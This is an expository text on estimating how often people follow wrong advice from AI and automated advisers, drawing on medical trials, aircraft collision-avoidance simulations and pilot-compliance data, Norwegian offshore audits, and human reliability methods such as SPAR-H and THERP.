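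In all three studies with an unaided comparison on the same cases, wrong advice added 17 to 19 percentage points to the error or agreement rate. The close match is partly luck, since the estimates are imprecise and the tasks differ. The total P(Hf|Mf) varies more, from about 0.38 in the trial with optional advice to 0.80 for inexperienced radiologists, but is always well above one in ten. If an adviser fails on 5% of demands, this range implies that bad advice will be followed by a wrong decision on 19 to 40 of every 1,000 demands.

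### What reduces the harm

People might resist wrong advice better if they had to decide before seeing it. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. It does not eliminate the problem, because every doctor in the dermatology study answered first, and they still abandoned 35% of their correct answers when the assistant was wrong. The mammography readers were also told to look at the films before the prompts. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice immediately, so neither can show how much this precaution helped. In an alarm flood, an operator may not have time to decide twice. If the adviser detects the fault before she does, she will have no earlier decision to record.

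*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial that tested displayed confidence in combination with other information. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

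Those 7.6 points are about half of the 14 points lost to deliberate errors in the ChatGPT-4o trial, although the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The errors may also have been easy for the light to flag, because the researchers planted them and the three other models had no particular reason to share them. In real use, language models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and the light would then be green beside a wrong diagnosis. A trial with natural errors would show how much of the 7.6 points remains.

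Explanations have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses shown, even though the explanations contained errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who had seen a misleading answer did no better after they also saw the model's reasoning. However, the estimates are extremely imprecise: one odds ratio is 54, with an interval from 7 to about 6,900.

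The format of advice may affect how well people use it. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which step-by-step reasoning gave the best diagnostic accuracy. A list of alternative diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This result counts against the expectation that showing alternatives will keep people open-minded.

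*Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. This could reconcile some of these results. For the operator whose outlet valve has stuck shut, the explanation "the valve signal reads open" repeats the false signal and makes the wrong diagnosis sound better supported. A prompt to compare the valve signal with the flow downstream gives her a check she can do in seconds. The citations in the dermatology study may have failed for a similar reason, since it takes expertise to recognize that a real source only seems to support a wrong answer.

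Telling people that advice comes from a machine does not seem to help either. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made people less accurate, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

Training is harder to assess. The doctors in the ChatGPT-4o trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and planted errors still lowered their scores considerably. The trial shows that such a course is not enough to prevent this effect, but because all the doctors had taken it, the trial doesn't show how untrained doctors would have fared.

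Professional experience appears to offer some protection in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, while in the re-analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues the most discriminating readers lost the most. These findings are compatible because years of experience and discriminating ability differ, and able readers have more correct decisions to lose. Without the aid, the six best readers had recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the others 29%. A company that assigns its best operators to supervise an adviser should therefore not assume that the adviser cannot make their decisions worse.

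### From the laboratory to the workplace

All these experiments contain far more errors than a useful adviser would make. The aid missed two-thirds of the cancers in the 2004 study, 30% of the suggestions after the trust-building phase were wrong in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, and the ChatGPT trials planted errors in half the cases. Experimenters can hardly avoid this, because they need about 96 independent responses to wrong advice to estimate an acceptance rate near 50% to within 10 points either way. If the adviser failed once in 1,000 demands, they would have to observe about 96,000 demands to collect that many.

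People who meet many errors may become suspicious, and the experiment then underestimates how often they would accept a rare one. But they become suspicious only if they notice the errors, and several of the mammography readers did not. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that readers adjust their decisions to the number of cancers and missed prompts they expect. These readers expected the aid to be as good as before, so the experiment may have been closer to normal use than its error rate suggests.

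Participants also know they are being tested. They may check more carefully than on an ordinary shift, or less carefully because no patient or industrial plant is at risk. Alberdi and colleagues cite research in which mammographers' accuracy in a test correlated only weakly with their accuracy in the clinic. Working conditions also differ. Cusacovich and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases and barred the doctors from using other diagnostic aids. Both choices would tend to make the AI look more useful, and its errors harder to catch, than in a clinic where doctors can order a blood test.

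The experiments are too short to show how long use affects the acceptance of wrong advice. Six cases in 75 minutes cannot reproduce the trust that builds up when an adviser has been right for months, and ten correct suggestions at the start of a session are a weak substitute. Long use could make people accept wrong advice more often, or less often if they gradually learn where the system tends to fail.

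Planted errors can bias the estimate of P(Hf|Mf) in either direction. Randomly chosen cases will include many that people find easy, whereas a model's real mistakes tend to occur on harder ones. In the dermatology study, the doctors working alone were wrong on 48% of the questions the assistant got wrong and 27% of the others. Planting errors at random would have missed this difference and made the estimate too low. But inventing the most tempting wrong diagnosis for every case may make it too high.

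A plant could avoid some of these problems by replaying its adviser's real mistakes during routine simulator training. If each of 20 operators saw 20 suggestions, one of them wrong, in a monthly session, the plant would collect 100 responses to wrong suggestions in five months at an error rate of 5%. Each operator would contribute five of these responses, so the responses would not be fully independent and the uncertainty would be somewhat larger than 10 points. The plant would also have to show operators the correct diagnosis after each session so that they did not leave believing the wrong one, and that feedback might make them more careful than operators elsewhere.

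## Simulations, operating records and audits

Experiments can measure how people respond to wrong advice, but they are too small to show how often advice leads to an accident in real use. Engineers have estimated that risk for aircraft collision avoidance since the early 1980s by simulating encounters between aircraft. Radar records now also show how pilots respond to the advice.

Commercial airliners carry TCAS II, and ACAS Xa is its intended successor. Both tell pilots to climb, descend or level off in the last minute before a possible collision. Neither system's advice comes from machine learning. TCAS II follows fixed rules, while ACAS Xa looks up its advice in tables that engineers calculated in advance from a mathematical model of aircraft and pilots, as *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023) explains. The results therefore don't show how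 often a machine-learning adviser fails, but the same method can be used to study one.

### Simulating encounters with and without the system

Real near-collisions between aircraft are too rare for testing a collision-avoidance system, so engineers generate artificial encounters. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) used an *encounter model* built from nine months of US radar data, covering 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. The model describes how often aircraft climb, descend and turn in different parts of the airspace, and how these movements are correlated. The study used 500,000 pairs of flight paths drawn from the model by computer, each about a minute long.

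Recorded flight paths include manoeuvres that pilots made in response to TCAS advisories. If a simulation model used these paths unchanged, it would probably underestimate the risk without TCAS. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, therefore removed the effect of recorded advisories before building its model from 12 million flight hours of radar data (*European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report*, 2022).

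A *pilot-response model* specifies how the pilot responds to an advisory. In the International Civil Aviation Organization's standard model, the pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of *g* until the aircraft reaches the advised rate of climb or descent. In the usual alternative, the pilot ignores every advisory.

The computer runs each encounter with and without the system and counts near-collisions (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). The *risk ratio* compares the two results:

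risk ratio = P(near-collision with the system) / P(near-collision without it)

In the US model, an aircraft has an encounter about every 61 flight hours, and 0.31% of encounters would become near-collisions without TCAS, or about one near-collision in 20,000 flight hours. With version 7.1 of TCAS II on both aircraft and pilots who respond in the standard way, the risk ratio is 1.59%, which gives about one near-collision in 1.2 million flight hours.

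Each encounter runs twice, with and without TCAS, so the near-collisions that remain with TCAS are either unresolved (they occur in both runs) or induced (they occur only with TCAS). Dividing each count by the number of near-collisions without TCAS gives two partial risk ratios that add up to the total risk ratio.

| Both aircraft have TCAS 7.1 | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
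| Both pilots respond | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% |
| One pilot does not respond | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% |

The TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate their advice so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. A pilot who follows an advisory can therefore fly into the path of one who does not. When one pilot ignores the advice, unresolved risk rises about fourfold and induced risk about fourteenfold. If the other aircraft has no TCAS, the risk ratio is 12.29%.

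The division into unresolved and induced risk depends partly on the counting convention. Altimeters are imprecise, so even an encounter that ends with a safe displayed separation has some chance of being a near-collision. Suppose the advice increases the separation between two aircraft from 60 to 187 feet. The aircraft are safer, but under a strict convention, part of the small remaining risk counts as induced by the system. EUROCONTROL counts that part as unresolved unless the advice made the aircraft cross in altitude. The total risk is the same either way, but the induced shares in two studies can be compared only if both use the same convention.

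### The same system in different skies

Under an older European encounter model, TCAS 7.1 has a risk ratio of 2.0% when both pilots respond and 20.2% when one does not, about twice the US figure. Espindle and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the demand profile. In the US model, 60–75% of aircraft in encounters fly level, compared with 35–55% in the European one, and TCAS predicts an aircraft's path less reliably when the aircraft is changing altitude.

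On their figures, differences in how often the other aircraft is changing altitude explain less than a fifth of the gap between the US and European risk ratios. Against aircraft without TCAS, version 7.0 has a risk ratio of 10.8% if the other aircraft is level and 16.1% if it is not. In the US mix, 70% are level, which gives 12.4% overall. If 65% were changing altitude, the top of the European range, the ratio would rise only to 14.2%, but the European model gives 23.1%. The rest of the gap must come from differences within the level and non-level classes or in how the models were built. A plant that adjusts another plant's risk figure for its own mix of upsets could be wrong for the same reason.

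A simulation also contains only the behaviour that someone put into it. TCAS 7.0 sometimes failed to reverse its advice when the other aircraft moved the wrong way. European modellers discovered this in 2000, and investigators believe it was a factor in the collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. But EUROCONTROL acknowledges that its previous encounter model did not adequately represent such encounters.

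Monitoring of real flights revealed another fault. The spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but between 2001 and 2005 an unexpectedly high number did the opposite. A simulation in which pilots always understand the instruction could not have revealed this problem. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off".

### What pilots do with the advice

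Real pilots respond far less reliably than the standard model assumes. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* cites radar data on 80,955 encounters near 20 large US airports in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. Pilots responded to 62% of these advisories when approaches to parallel runways were excluded. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, the answers implied that pilots follow about 89% of advisories.

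A direct record of an aircraft's movements does not by itself establish whether the pilot complied with an advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, examined 1,176 advisories from a year of European radar data and classified the responses in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with fixed thresholds. Method B allows for the pilot's reaction time and the aircraft's limited acceleration.

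| Response after eight seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | not separate | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The difference is large because pilots need time to respond. A pilot in level flight who is told to descend has five seconds to react and then needs 3.1 seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute, so even a perfect response falls slightly short after eight seconds. A pilot who is climbing fast and must level off will keep climbing for a while, which Method A can classify as "opposite". For advisories to stop climbing, the share of opposite responses fell from 42% after eight seconds to 14% after sixteen. The radar data also update only every four seconds, so the exact time of the advisory is uncertain.

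The usual way to include compliance in a simulation is to mix the results for a responding and a non-responding pilot. If *R* is the response rate, then for two aircraft with TCAS 7.1

risk ratio = *R* × 1.59% + (1 − *R*) × 9.61%

This formula assumes that at least one of the two pilots always responds. If each responds independently with probability *R*, and the original risk remains when neither does, the calculation becomes

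risk ratio = *R*² × 1.59% + 2*R*(1 − *R*) × 9.61% + (1 − *R*)² × 100%

Against an aircraft without TCAS, no second pilot can compensate, so the risk ratio is *R* × 12.29% + (1 − *R*) × 100%. The next table applies these formulas to the recorded response rates. (Neither the US simulation nor the compliance studies made this combination.)

| Response rate | Usual formula | Including cases where neither responds | Other aircraft without TCAS |
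|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (standard model) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 12% |
| 90% (Europe, Method B) | 2.4% | 4.0% | 21% |
| 73% (Europe, climb and descend only) | 3.8% | 12% | 36% |
| 62% (US, climb and descend only) | 4.6% | 20% | 46% |

At a response rate of 62%, leaving out the cases where neither pilot responds understates the risk by a factor of about four. The pilots' behaviour also affects the risk much more than the software version does. Raising the response rate from 62% to 90% would lower the risk ratio against an aircraft without TCAS by about 25 percentage points, whereas upgrading from version 7.0 to 7.1 lowers it by less than 0.2.

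These figures are rough. The European rates count weak responses as responses, which makes the risk look too low. But the most common reason pilots in the survey gave for not following an advisory, cited by 45%, was that they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it, so a pilot who ignores the advice may still avoid the collision. The two pilots also may not act independently, since in clear weather each can see the other.

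Using an average response rate can also make simulations underestimate the collision risk. Londner and Moss object in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* that standard models assume pilots behave the same way in every encounter, although the geometry of the encounter and the sequence of advisories affect whether they respond. If pilots respond least often in the encounters where their response matters most, multiplying the averages leaves out a covariance, as it did for the mammography aid.

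Simulating one idealised pilot can also bias a comparison between two systems. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* varied the timing and strength of pilots' responses while keeping the pilots fully compliant. In encounters with turns or changes in vertical speed, near-collisions rose by 13–30% with TCAS II and by 34–600% with ACAS Xa. The largest increase was from a risk of only about 5 in 100,000. ACAS Xa remained safer except in the most complex encounters, but tests with one idealised pilot had overstated its advantage.

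### Shadow running

Before anyone acts on a new system's suggestions, its owner can test it by *shadow running*, in which the system receives live data and produces suggestions that the people doing the work do not see. This tests the system on the real mix of cases and data faults, which a test set may lack.

EUROCONTROL similarly ran both collision avoidance systems, ACAS Xa and TCAS II, on the same recorded radar tracks. ACAS Xa issued 638 advisories, about 60% fewer than the 1,624 from TCAS II. But it gave no corrective advisory in 13 of 86 very close encounters, compared with 2 for TCAS II. EUROCONTROL accepted this because its safety simulations, equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours, showed no substantial increase in collision risk from these omissions.

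Recorded cases can also expose errors in a simulation. ACAS Xa caused 39% more large departures from the planned altitude than TCAS II on the radar tracks, but 24% fewer in the artificial encounters. EUROCONTROL gives more weight to the radar result because real tracks are less prone to distortion.

Running a control-room adviser in shadow mode, where operators don't see its suggestions, also provides a baseline for how operators perform without it. In a hypothetical example, an adviser runs this way during 400 plant upsets, and engineers later establish the cause of each.

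| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 322 | 58 |
| Adviser wrong | 12 | 8 |

The adviser failed 20 times and the operators 66 times, so always following the adviser would have cut wrong decisions from 66 to 20. But shadow running does not measure how operators would have used the advice. If they had either kept their own decision or switched to the adviser's in each case, they could have made as few as 8 errors or as many as 78, so the shadow record is consistent with both a large benefit and some harm. They would have made 8 errors by accepting all 58 suggestions that would have corrected them and rejecting the 12 that would have misled them, and 78 by doing the reverse.

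The engineers who establish the causes must not know what the adviser suggested, or they may favour its diagnosis. The comparison is most reliable for the first suggestion in each upset, because once the operator departs from the advice, later suggestions respond to conditions that the operator's decisions helped create. 400 upsets will probably include none of the rare ones. Bergh's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety* describes a hypothetical automated drilling system that fails to recognise a kick, an inflow of fluid into the well that can lead to a blowout, because its training data contained too few unusual cases. A shadow run without such a kick would not reveal the fault.

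### Staged introduction

The next step is a *staged introduction*, in which a company shows the advice to operators on a few shifts or at a few sites and extends the system if the results are good. Choosing the shifts at random allows a fair comparison with those still working without the advice. If the company instead compares this year with last year, a new crew or a recent overhaul may account for the difference.

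Many plants have too few upsets for this comparison. If the adviser reduces the operators' error rate from 16.5% to 10%, each group needs about 425 upsets for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Assigning whole shifts raises that number because decisions by the same crew resemble one another. A pilot with 30 upsets can reveal a confusing screen or a broken data feed, but it cannot establish that the adviser makes the operation safer.

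According to Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work at the regulator Havtil, Norway's rules already require companies using new technology offshore to set criteria for development, testing and use that represent the real conditions, and to demonstrate that the technology can meet the safety requirements. Lootz and colleagues consider testing and piloting before full deployment vital. The rules do not prescribe a randomised comparison.

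Monitoring has to continue after the last stage. EUROCONTROL cites two recent faults in how TCAS II equipment tracked other aircraft, which appeared despite careful validation and took more than a year to detect and correct. The tracking part of ACAS Xa was validated on only tens of thousands of flight hours, often from test flights, while the part that chooses the advice went through simulations equivalent to billions of hours. EUROCONTROL therefore recommends monitoring ACAS Xa throughout its operational life.

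### Logs of accepted and overridden suggestions

Once people see the advice, the system can record how they respond. Bergh lists a logging function and post-decision review among the requirements for safety-related AI. A useful log includes the suggestion, the data behind it, the software version, the operator's action, the time of each, and what later turned out to be true.

Operating records serve a different purpose from the operator's own check. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects one report. In systemic oversight, developers or managers look for patterns in data from days or weeks, as when a safety officer notices that a model is drifting. Systemic oversight can prevent future harm even when nobody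 caught the original error in time.

The override rate in a log does not measure the adviser's error rate, because operators can reject correct suggestions and accept wrong ones. Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 are wrong, and operators reject 10 of the wrong ones and 48 of the correct ones. The log would contain 58 overrides, close to the number of wrong suggestions, but only 10 of them would be rejections of wrong suggestions. The other 40 wrong suggestions would be among the 942 logged as accepted.

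A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret. If the same operators checked less carefully, they might reject only 2 of the wrong suggestions and 10 of the right ones. Overrides would fall from 58 to 12, and operators would accept 48 wrong suggestions instead of 40. The adviser would be no better, but the fall in overrides could look like growing trust in an improving system.

To estimate how often wrong advice is accepted, reviewers must therefore also examine accepted suggestions. In the original example, they might review all 58 overrides and a random 94 of the 942 acceptances. They would expect to find about 4 wrong suggestions among those 94. The 95% interval would run from about 11 to 99 for the total number of wrong suggestions accepted, and from 52% to 91% for the acceptance rate of wrong suggestions. Narrowing these intervals requires more reviews, each by someone who can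 determine the right answer.

For many decisions, even a careful reviewer cannot determine what would have happened otherwise. In the European pilot records, for example, climbing pilots who followed TCAS advice to level off passed the other aircraft at an average vertical distance of 615 feet, while those whom Method A classified as doing the opposite passed at 872 feet. Taken literally, this comparison suggests that pilots should disobey the advice.

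Michalski and Drozdowski reject that conclusion. Many of these aircraft were already due to level off 1,000 feet from the other one, so they would have been safe without the advisory, and most of the pilots classified as disobeying had levelled off later. The comparison also included only 7 opposite responses and 6 correct ones. For advisories to descend, where the planned flight path was less likely to keep the aircraft apart, average separation was 407 feet when pilots complied and only 60 feet when they did the opposite, but these averages come from just 4 and 2 cases respectively.

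A full assessment would need to know how far apart the same aircraft would have been without TCAS, which the radar never recorded. FlightGlobal reported that EUROCONTROL admitted the study was "not well placed" to determine directly whether incorrect responses had reduced safety. In aviation, engineers can estimate the flight path without TCAS by simulation. A plant with a good simulator could replay an upset and follow the rejected suggestion instead. A hospital has no comparable way to find out what would have happened if a doctor had chosen the other treatment.

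### Near misses in place of accidents

Accidents are too rare to supply the missing outcomes. At the simulated US rate for two responding pilots, the nine million flight hours in the European compliance study would contain about seven near-collisions, and most near-collisions do not end in a collision. Analysts therefore count less serious events that occur more often, such as near-collisions in aviation. In the Norwegian petroleum industry, Havtil has published annual counts of events such as gas leaks and well control incidents since 1999.

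Counts of near misses measure accident risk only if the share that become accidents stays about the same, and an adviser can change that share. Suppose one near miss in 200 used to end in an accident. The adviser halves the number of near misses, but in some of the remaining ones its advice leads operators to override the automatic trip, so that one in 50 now ends in an accident. Accidents have doubled even though near misses have halved. Lootz and colleagues make a more general version of this point about Havtil's own figures, which they say give too little information about possible surprises and rare catastrophic events.

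An overall average can also hide a deterioration in some conditions. EUROCONTROL found ACAS Xa safer than TCAS II across the whole airspace, but significantly less safe between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. It traced the difference to near-collisions that the system's advice induced by making two aircraft cross in altitude when one was following the other up or down. The added risk was very small compared with that from pilots who ignore advisories, and EUROCONTROL still recommended accepting the system. It could detect the problem only because it had simulated 6.6 million encounters of that type, more than any plant will log for one kind of upset.

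### What Havtil's audits have found

When companies have neither trials nor useful logs, a regulator can still examine how they justify their systems. Lootz and colleagues summarise what Havtil has learned since 2018 from audits, studies and meetings with the companies that build and use AI offshore. Most of the systems they describe help operators or engineers make decisions, though some have begun to control processes such as drilling under human supervision.

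Many of the experts and managers whom Havtil met argued that their systems would be safe because a person would always be there to detect a failure and intervene. In the conditional model, this amounts to claiming that people rarely accept wrong advice. Havtil found that developers and managers often did not know the research on how well people monitor automation. It also found that too little had been done to assess workload, excessive trust and whether operators could understand the situation when they had to take over. Given acceptance rates of 38–80% in the experiments with doctors, a company that relies on this argument needs measurements from its own operation.

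Some companies replied that user representatives had taken part in development. Havtil met such representatives, but projects sometimes involved them late, or they concentrated on normal operations rather than on how the system would perform as a barrier during a failure or an accident. This is a serious gap for an alarm-flood adviser, because operators can judge from daily use whether its screen is convenient but get little evidence about its advice in a rare upset. Safety delegates, who represent the workforce on safety matters, were frequently absent from projects, and specialists in human performance had little involvement.

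Risk assessments tended to examine one person using one system. A driller's cabin or control room contains several people and many systems, and errors can pass between them. If a planning tool and an adviser use the same faulty pressure reading, separate assessments may count each as a safeguard against the other's mistakes.

It was also sometimes unclear whether the supplier or the user would maintain the system. In other cases, suppliers did not tell buyers which digital solution a product contained or when they had changed it, and some did not document the model version. These omissions undermine the operating record, because a log that mixes several versions cannot show whether the current one is safe.

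Some of Havtil's findings were positive. Lootz and colleagues met developers who knew the hazards of the industry well and wanted to test their systems properly before use. Some strongly opposed plans to use language models to retrieve safety-critical information, because a small change in the output could distort the information. By contrast, the head of a major operating company said that the biggest risk with AI was not using it.

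By 2025, Havtil had received no reports of AI incidents, and Lootz and colleagues knew of no investigation of one anywhere in the petroleum industry. The lack of reports is not evidence of safety, because the industry had no criteria for what to report and Havtil had seen no systematic reporting inside the companies. If 3,000 demands pass without a reported failure, the usual upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate holds only if every failure would have been reported. If staff recognise and report only one failure in ten, the bound rises to 1%. Nobody can calculate a bound without knowing both the number of demands and the share of failures reported.

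An incident report may also omit the AI's part. If an operator accepts a wrong diagnosis from the AI and the vessel overfills, the report may list only an operator error and a stuck valve. Investigators would need to check what the AI displayed at the time, which they could do only if the system had logged it.

An audit can establish whether a company identified the major-accident scenarios, tested the system under realistic conditions and has evidence that operators can catch its errors. It can reveal a missing test years before an accident happens. But having all the required documents does not show how often the adviser fails or how often operators follow it when it does. Havtil also chooses its audits according to risk and does not report how many companies had each weakness, so its findings show that the weaknesses exist but not how common they are.

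## Expert judgement and human reliability analysis

When a company has no measurements of its own, it can ask experts how likely a human error is. Nuclear engineers have done this for decades with *human reliability analysis*, a family of methods for estimating the probability that a person fails at a defined task. The analyst starts from a general error rate for that kind of task, then adjusts it for the working conditions and for any earlier error that makes this one more likely.

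### From a task to a probability

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk – Human Reliability Analysis) is one of the simpler methods. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it in safety studies and inspections, and Petro-HRA adapts it for the petroleum industry. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* divides human error into failures of diagnosis and failures of action. The nominal error probability is 0.01 for a diagnosis, such as working out why a level is rising, and 0.001 for an action, such as pressing the right button.

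The analyst then rates eight performance-shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a fixed multiplier. Boring and Blackman describe the typical ratings as nominal, degraded and severely degraded, with an enhanced rating for some factors. For example, high stress doubles the error probability, while a good interface halves it and a misleading one multiplies it by 50.

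Take the panel operator who must decide whether a valve has stuck or a gauge is faulty. On a calm shift, her probability of a wrong diagnosis is the nominal 0.01. In an alarm flood, the analyst might rate her time as barely adequate (×10), her stress as high (×2) and the problem as moderately complex (×2), which gives 0.4. With several bad ratings, a simple product can exceed 1, so for three or more SPAR-H uses a correction in which *N* is the nominal value and *C* is the product of the multipliers:

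error probability = *N* × *C* / [*N* × (*C* − 1) + 1]

For the alarm flood this gives 0.01 × 40 / (0.01 × 39 + 1) = 0.29.

SPAR-H has no rating for a machine adviser. An analyst would probably treat the adviser as part of the interface and rate the interface "good", but it is misleading on demands where the adviser is wrong. If the adviser is wrong on 5% of demands, a fairer estimate would weight the "good" rating at 95% and the "misleading" rating at 5%.

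| Probability of a wrong diagnosis | Calm shift | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0.010 | 0.29 |
| Adviser rated "good" throughout | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| "Good" on 95% of demands, "misleading" on 5% | 0.030 | 0.21 |

The adviser halves the operator's errors on a calm shift under the single rating but triples them under the split rating. She errs on only 1% of calm demands by herself, so an adviser that misleads her on 5% is of little use. The adviser helps during the flood under either rating. The multipliers come from a handbook, not from trials of any adviser, so the table shows only how much the results depend on a rating that the analyst has to choose.

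### How well the estimates match real errors

In 1997, Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 British assessors to estimate error probabilities whose true values the experimenters knew. Each assessor used one of three methods, including THERP and HEART, two older methods related to SPAR-H. About 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true value. That may be accurate enough to tell a dangerous task from a safe one, but the effects in the table, a halving or a tripling, are much smaller than a factor of ten.

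In the International HRA Empirical Study, teams of analysts predicted how 14 crews would handle emergencies in a simulator in Halden, Norway. The analysts identified many of the conditions that gave the crews trouble, but different methods often gave very different probabilities for the same action. In a later US study, teams that applied the same method also disagreed. *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis* (Levine, 2025) draws on that study for causal models.

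The simulator results cannot show which estimate is right. If all 14 crews succeed at an action, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 19%, so the result fits a true rate of 1 in 1,000 about as well as 1 in 100. Yang and Park (2026) had the same difficulty in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, and analysed student operators because professionals rarely made errors on the simplified simulator.

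Part of the disagreement comes from the experts' ratings. In *InSight-R*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts rely on personal judgement both to choose which errors to study and to rate the conditions, so another analyst may not reproduce the result. They propose recording operators' actions in a simulator and flagging the steps where people often err or take unusually long. This would make the choice of errors more objective, but someone would still have to turn the flagged steps into probabilities.

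### A checker who has already seen the answer

The last adjustment accounts for *dependence*, where one failure makes the next more likely. Dependence matters a great deal for machine advice because safety arguments often present the operator as a check on the machine.

The usual formulas come from THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), whose handbook dates from 1983. Let *N* be the probability that a checker fails when working independently. The analyst picks one of five levels of dependence, according to how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time. The checker's failure probability after an earlier failure is then

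*a* + (1 − *a*) × *N*

where the weight *a* depends on the level. One can think of *a* as the share of occasions on which the checker simply repeats the first error. On the rest, she checks as well as she would alone.

| Dependence | Weight *a* | Formula | Result for *N* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *N* | 0.01 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.15 |
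| High | 1/2 | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.51 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an adviser fails on 5% of demands, and an operator checking its answers has a 1% chance of missing an error if her judgement is independent of the adviser's. Assuming independence, the operator misses wrong advice on 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of demands, or one in 2,000. With high dependence, her chance of missing an error rises to 50.5%, so she misses wrong advice on 0.05 × 0.505 ≈ 0.025 of demands, or about one in 40. If dependence is high, an analyst who assumes independence therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of about fifty.

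This error grows with the checker's assumed reliability, from about fivefold for *N* = 0.1 to five-hundredfold for *N* = 0.001. Under high dependence, even a checker who never errs alone misses half the failures, so training her to work more accurately alone barely changes the result. Changing *a* would help much more, for instance by having her reach a diagnosis from separate instruments before the advice appears.

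An operator who reads a diagnosis on the same screen, from the same sensors, and decides within a minute seems to qualify for high dependence. But Yang and Park report that the handbook gave no documented basis for the weights and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park have now begun to estimate the weights from the student data, which come from a simulated reactor start-up. Their eight example pairs of actions give values of *a* from 20% to 100%. These are probably too high. At least one student failed both actions in every pair shown, whereas a pair without a joint failure would have given zero, and the two values of 100% rest on one student and two students. The calculation also sets *N* at SPAR-H's 0.001, although these students failed individual steps in 6–33% of trials. For one pair, the weight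 drops from 53% to 30% if *N* is instead the 33% rate at which students failed the second step. (That rate may already include some dependence, so the true weight could lie in between.)

Three of the medical experiments with wrong advice had an unaided comparison on the same cases. In these, error or agreement rates rose from 39–48% without the advice to 56–66% with it. By the same formula, this corresponds to weights of about 28–35%, between moderate and high dependence. For a checker with *N* = 0.01, these weights would give a failure probability of about 0.3, thirty times the independent value. However, the doctors in these experiments found the cases hard, and someone who is right 99% of the time alone may resist wrong advice better.

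### Formulas for crews, applied to machines

THERP was designed for people, such as a second technician who checks the first one's valve settings. A machine adviser differs in ways that a single weight cannot express. Even if the operator ignores the advice completely, she and the adviser may fail together because both rely on the same false valve signal. Her earlier actions may also have misled the adviser, as when doctors in simulated consultations chose the questions whose answers the AI received.

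*Report 5*, a 2026 study of AI advice in nuclear control rooms, identifies the dependence model as the main obstacle to adapting SPAR-H. An analyst can add multipliers for the AI's reliability and for how well the operator's trust matches it, but the dependence model only links one human error to the next. It cannot handle an earlier action, an AI recommendation and the operator's response together. *Report 5* favours IDHEAS-ECA, a newer US method that analyses detection, understanding, decision-making, action and teamwork separately, because its teamwork part already covers interaction within a crew. A third method, ATHEANA, looks for circumstances that make the wrong action seem right, such as a persuasive but wrong diagnosis. The probabilities in *Report 5* are all illustrative, because it found no data from nuclear trials of AI as of April 2026.

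The companion page *PSA Integration* puts the AI adviser into an event tree with four paths: the adviser is right or wrong, and the operator follows or overrides it. This is close to the mammography researchers' conditional model. The page suggests entering pessimistic values and checking whether the adviser still brings a net benefit. This first test is useful but severe, because if operators always follow wrong advice, an adviser that fails on 5% of demands can never pass it when assisting an operator who errs on 1% of demands when working alone.

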